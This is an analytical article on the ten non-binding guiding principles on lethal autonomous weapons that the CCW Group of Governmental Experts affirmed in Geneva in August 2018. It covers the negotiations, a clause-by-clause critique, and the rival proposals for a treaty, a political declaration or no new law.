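# The ten "possible guiding principles" on autonomous weapons of August 2018

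## The expert group and its August 2018 meeting

The ten "possible guiding principles" are short statements about autonomous weapons. A group of government experts affirmed them in Geneva in the early hours of 1 September 2018, after a week of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, chaired the group. Two of the principles are that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles create no legal duty. Many of the states at the meeting had wanted a decision to start negotiating a treaty, but the group recommended only that it meet again in 2019 to continue discussions.

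Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the CCW's name for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2018 the member states had no agreed definition, and they disagreed about whether such weapons already existed. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) includes a hard case that delegates discussed, an anti-tank artillery weapon that had been in service for fifteen years and that two states had found lawful. A person chooses the target area and fires. Two submunitions then scan the ground with heat and radar sensors, attack if they detect a target and destroy themselves otherwise. Nobody can call them back after release.

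International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on the conduct of war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and to take care to spare civilians (precaution). Speakers disagreed from the first day of the August session about whether machines can follow these rules. Knut Dörmann, chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued that a weapon which starts an attack by itself makes the place, time and nature of that attack uncertain, and so may well break the rules. A lieutenant colonel from the US military academy at West Point thought that autonomy would help armies in uncertain surroundings because machines would decide faster and more accurately than people. Few in the room agreed with the officer, according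 to *A simple premise* (Acheson, 2018), a report for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that campaigns for a ban.

### A framework treaty that runs on consensus

States negotiated the CCW in 1979–80 as a framework convention, with general provisions in the main text and separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. The five protocols cover non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The parties can add protocols on new weapons that concern them, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could take that form. They outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them, as Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, recalled in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

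About 125 states had joined the treaty, which calls them High Contracting Parties. They include the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Gill (2020), in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, describes the presence of the countries with growing abilities in AI as one of the forum's advantages.

Those countries also hold a veto, as every party does, because the CCW decides by consensus and a text passes only if no party objects. In the UN General Assembly a majority is enough, so one government cannot block a text there. Kane thought this difference clearly mattered to the states that chose the CCW for the subject. In May 2018 she predicted that a negotiating mandate was very unlikely, and that the states opposed to it would also resist any move to the Assembly. The consensus rule also applies to smaller matters,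 such as the length of meetings. The expert group recommended ten days of meetings for 2019, but in November 2018 the parties approved seven, at Russia's insistence, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The consensus rule was still in force when Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that 128 states would discuss a non-binding text.

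### From informal meetings to a formal group

The subject reached the UN as a question of human rights. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, warned the Human Rights Council about robots that select and engage targets by themselves. He was the first to raise the alarm, according to *What are LAWS?*, a background page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Key delegations then pushed for the CCW to take over, arguing that it was a matter of arms control and the law of war. Gill later wrote that these delegations included the main owners and users of armed drones. Some states, including Sierra Leone, Costa Rica, Mexico, the Holy See and Honduras, were uneasy about the change of forum because they saw the subject essentially as a human rights issue.

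The CCW parties began with three informal meetings, in May 2014 under a French chair and in April 2015 and April 2016 under a German one. Attendance rose to 94 states. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference turned the meetings into a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and named Gill as chair. The group was "open-ended", which SIPRI explains as meaning that all CCW parties could take part, along with observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. The "experts" were therefore government delegations. By contrast, the General Assembly's expert groups on cyber security have had fifteen to twenty-five members.

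The group started late because too many parties had not paid their dues, and the first of two weeks of talks planned for 2017 was cancelled. Kane named Brazil as apparently the main debtor, with nothing paid since 2010. *Report on Activities* (2018), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of groups that wants a ban, called 2017 a "lost year". The group did agree on a set of conclusions at its only session that year, from 13 to 17 November. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* records that these included statements that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. Both points reappeared as principles in 2018.

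For 2018 the parties granted ten more days, which the group split between 9–13 April and 27–31 August. Across the two sessions 84 parties took part, with Egypt, which had signed the treaty but not joined it, and five observer states. The mandate, printed in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of the parties' annual meeting, was brief. The group was to work by consensus, adopt a report by consensus and submit it to the parties in November 2018. Nothing in it told the group to draft an agreement, which made it a discussion mandate and not a negotiating one. UNODA lists four agenda items:

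- Characterisation of the weapons. Some delegations held that the group needed a working definition before it could deal with the risks. Others did not want the lack of one to hold up the talks.
- The human element in the use of lethal force, meaning how people and machines interact while states develop, deploy and use these weapons.
- Military applications of related technologies. Two panels of five specialists, one in April and one in August, spoke on this.
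- Possible options for dealing with the humanitarian and security problems, "without prejudging policy outcomes". The rival proposals for a treaty, a political declaration or no new law came up here.

### Gill's method

Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva. He held that states had to diagnose the problem correctly before prescribing solutions. He set aside questions that might have stopped the talks, wrote down what delegations seemed to share as "emerging commonalities", and put their disagreements into a chair's summary. He later wrote that the summary was a practical way to record different views on the outcome without blocking progress on the substance.

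In April the group approached the definition through what Gill called a "LEGO exercise", in which delegates stacked up attributes that an autonomous weapon might have, such as self-learning or the absence of human control after activation, without choosing among them. Gill argued that an early definition could have missed routes to such weapons because the technology was still developing. He also thought some delegates must have remembered the CCW's failed talks on cluster munitions in 2011, since definitions in disarmament treaties can contain exemptions for particular countries.

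The wording on human control was equally contentious. Campaigners and many states spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April session, Gill printed columns of alternatives that could be combined into 192 phrases: four verbs (from "maintaining" to "preserving"), six qualifiers (from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of") and eight nouns (from "participation" to "decision").

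His way round the vocabulary was a diagram, the "sunrise slide", which divides a weapon's life into stages and asks what people do at each. The April version had four stages. By August delegates had added one before and one after, and had put training into the deployment stage. The numbering in the final report starts at zero:

- 0: political direction before development, including national policy on which weapons to develop.
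- 1: research and development. Designers must build hardware and software that let an operator actually exercise control.
- 2: testing, evaluation and certification.
- 3: deployment, training, and command and control. People set and change the weapon's mission, and keep communication links with it, even if intermittent ones.
- 4: use and abort. The operator needs to know the weapon and its surroundings well enough to decide, and to be able to override it.
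- 5: assessment after use. To hold someone to account, investigators may need a weapon whose actions they can record, audit or explain.

The slide let governments that disagreed about "control" discuss the same things, and some of them welcomed an alternative to a single "silver bullet" formula. But if human involvement at any stage counts, a state can cite careful design, testing and training as involvement even for a weapon that nobody can stop once it is on its way, like the artillery submunitions. Delegates who defended the approach answered that spreading control over the stages does not dilute responsibility, since people remain accountable at every stage. Under the text the group adopted, human responsibility "could extend to intervention" in a weapon's operation, but only where possible or feasible, which leaves open whether people must be able to stop a weapon.

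The slide also distinguished national rules, which could cover every stage, from international or industry rules, whose reach could be limited. Gill later said that this did not exclude research and testing from international law, because states had not yet decided how far such regulation would go.

Kane consulted others involved in the talks and reported in May 2018 that some saw Gill as too cautious, "in a holding pattern", and that some felt his summary did not fully reflect their statements. She suggested that he appoint "friends of the chair", as Germany had done, to give states with other views more influence.

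### The last days of August

The August session had to end with a recommendation to the parties, and drafting began midweek. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists one paper called "Draft conclusions and recommendations" for each day from Wednesday 29 to Friday 31 August. The text of Saturday 1 September has a longer title, "Emerging commonalities, conclusions, and recommendations", which the final report kept. The added words suit a more tentative document, one that records where views were converging as well as what states had decided. The name "possible guiding principles" is also tentative, as is the proviso that the principles were "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

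Some of the bargaining was about structure. The group rejected a proposal to merge the passages on characterising the weapons with those on the human element, as Surber (2018) recorded for the ICT4Peace Foundation in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*. There was a case for merging them, since many governments defined the weapons by the degree of human control over them. The sharper disagreements were over whether to mention human rights law and the supposed benefits of autonomous weapons.

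Friday's meeting ran about eight hours over. According to Surber, it ended at 1:10 on Saturday morning. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* says Gill's report passed at 1:15. Delegates missed dinner and shared snacks.

Many of them had apparently not expected to negotiate principles at all. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, wrote that the principles had not been agreed in advance as an outcome of the group's work, and described confusion on Friday as governments realised they were expected to agree to a text that could affect later talks. This is a campaigner's impression, but the documents are fairly consistent with it. Neither the mandate nor the agenda mentions a set of principles, and in April Gill had gone no further than "common building blocks". But draft conclusions had been circulating since Wednesday, and the 2017 session had ended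 in much the same way, with two drafts from successive days in Reaching Critical Will's archive. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had also submitted a paper of "General Principles" in April. Governments were therefore probably surprised more by the weight the text would carry than by the idea of principles.

The official report, dated 23 October, has a warmer account in an annex, the chair's summary of the year's discussions. Gill wrote that delegations valued the principles as an "early harvest" that they could update as work progressed. He prepared the summary under his own responsibility, so it is better evidence of his view of the result than of the mood at one in the morning.

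In his 2020 article, Gill called the principles a negotiated outcome that would have been impossible had the group not agreed in 2017 that IHL applies. He accepted the criticism that principles may not be enough unless states tie them to practice and accountability. But he argued that on a complex and fast-moving subject, starting with principles lets states build up agreements over time without first choosing the form of an eventual international agreement. Acheson had already warned that governments can later use documents like this to limit discussion, which made the wording worth fighting over even at that hour.

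## The ten principles, clause by clause

The ten principles are in paragraph 21 of the expert group's 2018 report. The group first affirmed that its further work should be guided by international law, in particular IHL and the UN Charter, which limits when states may use force at all, and by "relevant ethical perspectives". Austria and Costa Rica had insisted on references to both ethics and human rights, as Acheson reported, but only ethics appears. The group then noted "potential challenges" that the technology poses to IHL, and affirmed the ten points "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

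An expert group cannot make law for the CCW's members. To make new law, the members would have to adopt a protocol, which would bind only the states that then joined it. The principles went through a much simpler procedure, in which the group adopted its report by consensus and the parties approved it at their annual meeting in November 2018, according to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*. A government that disregards a principle therefore breaks the law only where the principle repeats an existing legal duty of that government. Other governments can still quote the text against it, which is politically damaging. The "without prejudice" proviso reduces that damage, since any government can answer that it accepted the point only for the time being.

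Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, went through the principles paragraph by paragraph in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). The commentary follows the later version, in which the clauses from (c) onward moved down one letter, so its remarks on (h), for example, concern the 2018 clause (g). The group read the opening lines as a sign that the principles were guidance for further work and not its final product. The next chair used them that way, basing a new agenda item on the words about "potential challenges", according to a United Nations summary of the 2019 talks.

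| Clause | Content | Wording | Already law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones | Statement | Yes |
| (b) | People stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, across the weapon's whole life, because accountability cannot pass to machines | "must" | Largely, since IHL already puts its duties on people and states |
| (c) | States ensure accountability for new weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command | "must" | Yes |
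| (d) | States determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | "must" | Yes, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| (e) | Those who develop or acquire the weapons consider physical security, hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation | "should be considered" | Not as such |
| (f) | Risk assessment and mitigation form part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any weapon | "should" | Only in part |
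| (g) | States consider using the technology to uphold IHL and other legal duties | "consideration should be given" | No |
| (h) | Policymakers do not treat the technology as if it were human | "should not" | No |
| (i) | CCW talks and measures do not hamper peaceful uses | "should not" | No |
| (j) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject | Statement | No |

The word "must" occurs only in the three clauses on responsibility, accountability and weapons reviews, where states already had most of the duties. The clauses on security and risk add more that is new, but they use "should". Clauses (e) and (g) call only for certain matters to be considered, so a government could consider the risk of proliferation, export the weapon anyway, and still have followed (e). Most of the clauses do not name anyone who has to act, and only (d) mentions states.

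### Law, responsibility and weapons reviews

No government in the talks had argued that IHL did not apply, so Article 36 described clause (a) as the defeat of a "straw man". But governments drew different conclusions from their agreement that IHL applied. The United States and Russia held that existing law was also sufficient. Acheson (2018) reported this position in *New law needed now* under the slogan "apply and comply". Ayman Sorour of Protection, a non-governmental organisation, replied that states which called existing law sufficient had clearly violated it in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. Clause (a) affirms that the law applies but does not address whether it is sufficient, so it is compatible with both positions.

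Clause (b) rules out blaming the machine. Dominique Lambert, a Belgian philosopher of science, had told the group in April that nobody can hold a machine accountable or punish it. Armed forces found this easy to accept. *Enhanced distinction* (2019), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that does not represent the committee's position, defends the military view. It quotes the American delegation's answer to Gill, who asked in 2017 whether existing military command could accommodate such weapons. The delegation replied that commanders authorise force based on the tactical situation, their training and the weapon's tested performance, and are accountable for the decision in every case.

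Article 36 agreed that the point was worth affirming but thought it missed the real difficulty. An army might authorise a weapon with very wide freedom of action. The officer who launches it will be accountable under military rules, but may have had so little influence on what it hit that holding the officer responsible for the outcome would be unreasonable. The group feared that as armies grew used to such weapons, they would spread accountability and responsibility through the system until "neither really fall anywhere at all". The reference in (b) to the weapon's whole life cycle does not help much, because it does not divide responsibility among designers, commanders and operators.

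The group found clause (c), on the chain of command, awkwardly worded but somewhat useful. It implies that any gap in accountability comes from how people organise the use of a weapon and is not an inevitable result of the technology.

Clause (d) closely follows the weapons-review duty in Additional Protocol I. It begins "In accordance with States' obligations", so a country outside the Protocol takes on no new obligation. The United States is one such country, though it does review its weapons. The advocacy group Article 36 noted that this wording also avoids implying that the full duty is customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty.

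Delegates had raised harder questions about reviews, recorded in the annex to the United Nations report. Dörmann listed four difficulties: which changes to a weapon require a new review, what criteria to apply, how to find enough expertise, and how to deal with uncertainty, which makes testing difficult. Others asked whether states would have to review a self-learning weapon again each time it changed itself. Only a few reviews are public, so outsiders can hardly judge their quality, and some delegates worried that outside verification would interfere in national affairs. In a separate passage on the human element, the group did agree that states must review modifications that significantly change how an existing weapon is used, but it did not include this in the principles.

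### Security and risk

Clause (e) deals with people who might steal, buy or take over an autonomous weapon. It mentions terrorist groups, hacking and "data spoofing", which means feeding a system false information. Article 36 objected that the clause could apply to any weapon. It also called the reference to terrorist groups a backward step, because any party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror and the label brings political disputes into a legal forum.

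The group was more hopeful about clause (f), on risk assessment. The clause covers "any weapons systems" and does not depend on a treaty, so it could lead governments to look for problems that a legal review might miss, such as unpredictable behaviour or harm that builds up over many attacks. The ICRC post gives examples of mitigation from American research: locks that engage if a weapon malfunctions, ways for people to intervene during a mission, and live status reports to commanders. Of the ten principles, clause (f) is probably the closest to a new commitment, but states need not publish their assessments, and no level of risk rules a weapon out.

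### Upholding the law, and the dispute over "benefits"

The United States had argued throughout 2018 that autonomy could make war less dangerous for civilians. It submitted a paper on "humanitarian benefits" in April, and its slide presentation *Autonomy in Mine Countermeasures* (2018) covers clearing sea mines. In the system delegates heard about, an uncrewed boat carries underwater vehicles that find mines and other devices that disable them, and an operator on a mother ship can abort the mission. Delegates also discussed an underwater vessel, still in development, that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian vessel. Christopher Korpela, the West Point officer on the August panel, argued that if autonomy brought humanitarian benefits and compliance with IHL, using it would be more ethical than not using it.

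Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States repeatedly asked to explore the "benefits" or "advantages" of autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty*. The dispute reached the drafting on Thursday 30 August. Gill's draft conclusions suggested that autonomous weapons might have benefits for promoting or upholding compliance with international law, Acheson (2018) reported in *Effectuating our intention*. Australia asked for more detail on the benefits, while several other governments wanted every such reference deleted. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico kept objecting to the end.

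The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the campaign, said in *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018) that Cuba would not accept any wording that hinted at benefits. He said the other side gave way, and the compromise removed the word "risks" but kept the risks themselves. The final text only partly matches this account. "Benefits" is missing from everything the states negotiated and appears only in the annexes. But "risks" still appears several times, including in clauses (e) and (f), so Sharkey may have meant a particular passage.

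Clause (g) may be what remained of the benefits language after these objections. The phrase about upholding compliance appears in both the clause and Acheson's account of the draft, and Article 36 attributed the thinking behind the clause mainly to the United States. But the link is an inference, since neither Acheson nor Sharkey connected the dispute with the clause.

Article 36 accepted that some weapons might reduce risk to civilians compared with older ones, and thought the clause should have been limited to that comparison. It mainly objected to the word "upholding". It argued that governments promoting the clause do not admit that their commanders currently break the law, so the clause identifies no problem for the technology to solve. It also argued that people can always comply without new technology, by calling off an attack or not launching it. The objection is strong against any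 claim that armies need autonomous weapons to obey the law, but weaker against the more modest claim that the more precise of two lawful attacks will usually harm fewer civilians.

### Anthropomorphism, civilian technology and the forum

Under clause (h), policymakers should avoid describing the technology as if it were a person. This supports clause (b), on human responsibility. The rule of proportionality binds the people who attack, so campaigners who object that a robot could not apply it are treating the robot as a person. Article 36 admitted that opponents of these weapons, including some non-governmental organisations, sometimes make this mistake. The warning applies equally to enthusiasts who expect machines to obey the law better than soldiers do.

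Clause (i) protects civilian research and trade. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, also asked in a statement that the talks not hamper civilian research or innovation in fields such as robotics. Article 36 thought it implausible that states would adopt a treaty that accidentally banned sensors and computers. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers had clearly not held back civilian technology. The group took the word "access" more seriously, because governments might restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, possibly for political reasons. The clause also refers to "intelligent autonomous technologies", a term the report does not define. Gill had introduced the similar phrase "intelligent autonomous systems" late in the week, and Acheson described delegates spending time working out what the new vocabulary meant.

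In clause (j) the members of the CCW affirm that it is "an appropriate framework" for dealing with autonomous weapons. This suits states that want to keep the subject in a forum where they hold a veto, but the wording does not exclude other forums. Article 36 pointed out that the members did not call the CCW "the" appropriate forum, and said the clause ended the text "on a flat note of insecurity".

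### What the principles leave out

The ten principles do not define autonomous weapons, prohibit anything, or mention human rights law. The last omission matters because IHL applies only in armed conflict. When police or border guards use force in peacetime, the main restraint is human rights law, which generally allows them to kill only to protect life.

Kane recalled that an early CCW meeting on autonomous weapons had acknowledged that both IHL and human rights law applied to all new weapons, and Acheson wrote that agreement on this was still widespread in 2016. At the August 2018 session, held in the Human Rights Council's chamber, the United States and Russia argued that human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. The principles therefore refer neutrally to "applicable international law" in clause (c) and "other applicable international legal obligations" in clause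 (g), which governments can read as including human rights law or not. The United Nations report mentions human rights law only in its annex, where Gill summarised a British engineer's remark that IHL sets a much higher threshold.

The missing standard of human control is harder to explain, because Gill's summary records that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept" for the talks. The word "control" occurs once in the ten principles, in "human command and control", where it refers to the military hierarchy. Boulanin and colleagues found what seemed a clear consensus that people should keep control of the weapons they use, but no agreement on the type or degree of control. Acheson (2018), in *Human control for human rights*, gave the range of views on 28 August:

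- Switzerland thought that for most states the open question was how to define control, and no longer whether they had a duty to exercise it.
- Japan would accept a machine that selected targets, provided that a person initiated the attack. Others wanted people to control both steps.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted human control in programming, development, activation and operation, because IHL requires those who plan and carry out attacks to make certain judgements themselves.
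- The United States opposed new international standards and warned against "stigmatising" new technologies.

In the American working paper for the session, the test was instead whether machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. Under this test, good engineering, testing and training could be enough even if no person chose the individual target.

States found it easier to agree on responsibility than on control. Responsibility concerns who is accountable for an attack, while control concerns what people must be able to do before and during it. A state can satisfy a duty of responsibility by punishing an officer after a weapon has killed the wrong people. At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in 2021, Sweden repeated the substance of clause (b) and also called for "meaningful human control", so it evidently did not think the clause already covered control.

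The best defence of the text is that the major military powers, including China, Russia and the United States, accepted it when any one of them could have blocked it. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the outcome two days later (United Nations, *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles*, 2018). According to Boulanin and colleagues, reaching agreement meant making the final document much slimmer than Gill's draft and altering its language to suit every state. But the principles were minimum points that the group could revise, and governments that rejected any new law had at least agreed that people must remain responsible. This defence is strong for clause (b), because a government that has accepted it would find it awkward to blame software for an unlawful attack. It is weaker on human control, where the group left out the point that most delegations considered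 central.

### The artillery round

The anti-tank artillery weapon in Gill's summary is a useful test of the principles because it is in service. Sweden probably presented it. Surber mentions a Swedish talk called "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?", and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Sweden presenting its "national experience" on 28 August. The weapon may be the Swedish BONUS round, which the ICRC post describes as a 155 mm shell with two submunitions that compare the vehicles they detect with a programmable database. The match is not exact, because the post mentions only infrared sensors, while Gill's summary mentions heat and radar.

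Once the operator has fired at a chosen area, each submunition can scan a circle 200 metres across, and it has to hit precisely because it relies on a metal slug and not on high explosive. The relevant clauses apply as follows:

- **(a), IHL:** The people who plan the attack need good reason to expect enemy vehicles in the area and no excessive harm to civilians. They have to judge this before firing, because nobody can stop the submunitions after release. If a bus then drives into the circle, its safety depends on the sensors.
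- **(b) and (c), responsibility and command:** The operator and the commanders answer for the attack. An army with a working chain of command can meet both clauses.
- **(d), legal review:** Two states have reviewed the weapon and passed it. That does not settle whether a particular crew may fire it at a road that refugees are using.
- **(e), security:** The owner should consider theft and resale, and also tampering if the target database is programmable.
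- **(f), risk:** The self-destruct mechanism is a mitigation measure. Testers should also find out how often the sensors mistake a lorry for a tank, but the clause sets no acceptable error rate.
- **(g), upholding the law:** The presenter argued that precision gives the weapon a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. A state that weighs this argument has done what the clause asks.

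The round therefore passes, and many people would think it should. But suppose a similar munition could search 200 square kilometres for a day. A person would still choose the area, commanders would still be accountable and lawyers could still review the weapon. IHL might well forbid most uses, because the crew could not know who would enter the area, but each state would decide that for itself. The ten principles do not limit the size of the area or the length of the search, or require that anyone be able to call the weapon back.

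A rule requiring human control over target selection would force states to decide such cases. It might also outlaw the existing round, depending on whether choosing an area counts as choosing a target. Eklund warned of this problem in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and concluded that meaningful human control was still too poorly defined to base regulation on and had to be reconciled with existing weapons that nobody disputes.

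## Treaty, declaration or no new law: the proposals of 2018

Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted states to negotiate a binding rule on human control. France and Germany preferred a political declaration on the same subject, while the United States and Russia wanted neither. The United Nations report sorts the proposals into four options, because it separates governments that wanted to clarify how existing law applies from those that thought no further legal measures were necessary. The group noted that the options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive", and some governments backed more than one.

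### A treaty on human control

Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a single sentence for the CCW parties to adopt in November 2018. It would have tasked an expert group with drafting a binding agreement that guaranteed "meaningful human control over critical functions" in these weapons. The sentence does not define meaningful human control, so the negotiators would have had to define it.

The Non-Aligned Movement asked for a treaty "stipulating prohibitions and regulations". The African Group wanted states to conclude one "at the earliest" and to ban weapons that are not under human control. Human Rights Watch (2018), a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the group that a duty to keep control was effectively equivalent to a ban on weapons without it. Brazil described its own proposal both ways at the UN General Assembly that October, first as a "positive obligation" and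 later as an obligation to outlaw any weapon that lacks human control. But the duty and the ban are equivalent only if they use the same threshold. In April the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) had asked for control over "each individual attack", a condition that the three governments' sentence does not contain.

The expert group's conclusions describe the proposal as a mandate to ensure "human control over the critical functions", omitting the sponsors' word "meaningful". The sponsors' exact wording appears only in Gill's annex, and the report does not explain the difference. The adjective mattered because "human control" alone could cover a person who presses a button whenever a screen prompts them. The omission committed nobody to anything, since the passage only describes what some states had proposed, but people who read only the conclusions would think the sponsors had asked for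 less than they did.

Acheson wrote that the "vast majority" of states wanted to start negotiating in 2019. That majority depends on counting the members of the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group, for which Venezuela and South Africa had spoken. In May 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed 32 governments that wanted new international law, 26 of which wanted a ban. Three of the 32 (Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe) were not parties to the CCW, and 84 states had attended the April session. India, for example, belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but was not on the list. The campaign invited members of both groups to confirm their support in national statements, so it evidently did not take that support for granted.

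The main argument for a treaty was timing, with Austria telling the General Assembly that states had to act "before diplomacy is overtaken by facts". Campaigners added that states had spent five years listing the problems with these weapons, and several delegations called for a moratorium on developing them. Acheson argued that treaties have been the best way to stigmatise particular weapons, and that they let states monitor disarmament and involve the industries concerned.

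Finland replied that states should not ban autonomous weapons before agreeing on their characteristics. The campaign thought that governments could best settle their differences over human control while negotiating, and in April it suggested that they could finish a new protocol by the end of 2019. That was very optimistic for a group without a working definition. Still, Finland's objection is stronger against a finished ban than against a mandate to draft one, because states usually agree on definitions during drafting. Opponents would also have kept their veto over the final text, although by accepting the mandate they would have conceded that a new rule was needed.

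### A political declaration

France and Germany had proposed their declaration in 2017. It would have affirmed that people should make the final decisions on the use of force and maintain control over autonomous weapons. Codes of conduct and confidence-building measures could have followed. The proposal also included a technology review to keep governments informed of new developments. Delegates discussed a standing group of technical experts that could give early warning. The declaration would have been no more binding than the ten principles, but it would have gone further by including human control.

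Supporters of the declaration disagreed about where it should lead. Some thought non-binding measures might be inadequate and saw the declaration as an interim step towards a treaty, perhaps a new CCW protocol. Others saw no need for new law. On 30 August Acheson listed twelve apparent supporters: France, Germany, Australia, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Switzerland. Six of them (Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden) were on the campaign's May list of states that opposed negotiating new law, while Sri Lanka was on the list of those that wanted it.

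Germany's own position was unclear. In September its foreign minister urged the General Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018), German officials then explained that the government was not pursuing a ban at that time but wanted a declaration with France "as a first step".

Supporters of a declaration argued that it would let governments record what they already agreed on and keep working on definitions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) dismissed "meek political declarations", along with codes of conduct, promises of transparency and more committees. Acheson accepted that voluntary commitments can help, and gave the example of the Safe Schools Declaration, in which about 80 governments had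 promised to protect education during war. But she thought such commitments were not enough for specific weapons, which states have usually dealt with by treaty.

Acheson also made the more practical objection that, in a consensus forum, the United States and Russia could block a declaration as easily as a treaty, and that both had said they would. If so, supporters of the declaration were giving up legal force without gaining the votes they needed. The objection is persuasive for a text adopted by the CCW, but it does not apply to a declaration that willing governments sign elsewhere, as they had done with the one on schools.

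Germany also proposed a smaller step, adding the words "with a focus on exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document" to the standard mandate for ten days of meetings. The group would still have had a discussion mandate, but it would have had to work towards a document. The amendment did not specify whether this would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. The mandate that the group finally recommended is the same as Germany's text without those words.

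### The case against new law

Supporters of existing law argued that IHL covers every weapon, whatever its technology. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called it a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons in armed conflict. It is already unlawful, for example, for a commander to use an autonomous weapon in a town if it cannot be used there without attacking civilians indiscriminately. Britain agreed that the law was sufficient. In a December 2017 letter quoted by UNA-UK, the Foreign Office added that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them".

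Some governments wanted to make the existing rules work better. They suggested harmonising legal weapons reviews, comparing national procedures to find shortcomings, and publishing a collection of good practice. These measures would need no treaty and would leave each government to judge its own weapons.

Russia concentrated on the lack of a definition. The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since no such weapons were in operation and states could not agree what they were. The paper makes several further points:

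- If states define the weapons by their critical functions, the definition will take in highly automated systems that armies already use. Russia held that these systems comply with IHL and sometimes perform better than people.
- It is doubtful whether anyone can devise criteria for how "significant" human control has to be.
- A definition should not divide weapons into "good" and "bad" ones according to the political preferences of some states.
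- People should keep control, and the officer who decides to use a weapon should be responsible for it, but each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

The first of these is a real difficulty for a treaty, as the Swedish artillery round shows. Russia's alternative also has problems. Its defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system includes equipment under an operator's remote control but excludes munitions, so it would cover some remotely operated vehicles but not the artillery round.

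The most ambitious argument was that restrictions could cost civilian lives. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) holds that military efficiency and the protection of civilians often coincide, because indiscriminate force wastes resources. The paper describes five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm:

- **Self-destruction or deactivation.** Anti-aircraft shells that miss can destroy themselves before they fall to the ground.
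- **Awareness of civilians.** Software can search hours of surveillance video and leave analysts more time for judgement.
- **Better estimates of damage.** Planners already use software to predict what a strike will do, and faster tools would let them repeat the estimate more often.
- **Automated targeting.** More accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years with hundreds of sorties before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. One missile under development was to deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its target.
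- **Less shooting in self-defence.** Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, and systems that shoot down incoming rockets give soldiers time to consider their response.

The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation and should not "stigmatize or ban" it. Its examples make a good case against a treaty that bans autonomy in general, but a weaker one against the Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean proposal, which concerned only the selection and attack of targets. That proposal would allow video analysis, damage estimates and self-destruct mechanisms. It would also allow the bombs used at Thanh Hoa, since people had chosen the bridge. The harder cases are the rocket defences and the CBU-105, an American bomb whose submunitions find and attack armoured vehicles. In support of these submunitions, the United States cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which it has not joined.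 The convention recognises that submunitions designed to detect and engage a single target can avoid indiscriminate effects. This example partly helps the other side, because the convention bans a class of weapon while exempting some that are more precise.

The American and Russian papers are also hard to reconcile, because the United States took its evidence from weapons in service or under development, while Russia held that existing systems were not autonomous weapons. If Russia was right, the good record of existing systems is weak evidence about future weapons that choose targets in less predictable surroundings. Otherwise, autonomous weapons already existed and the subject was not speculative.

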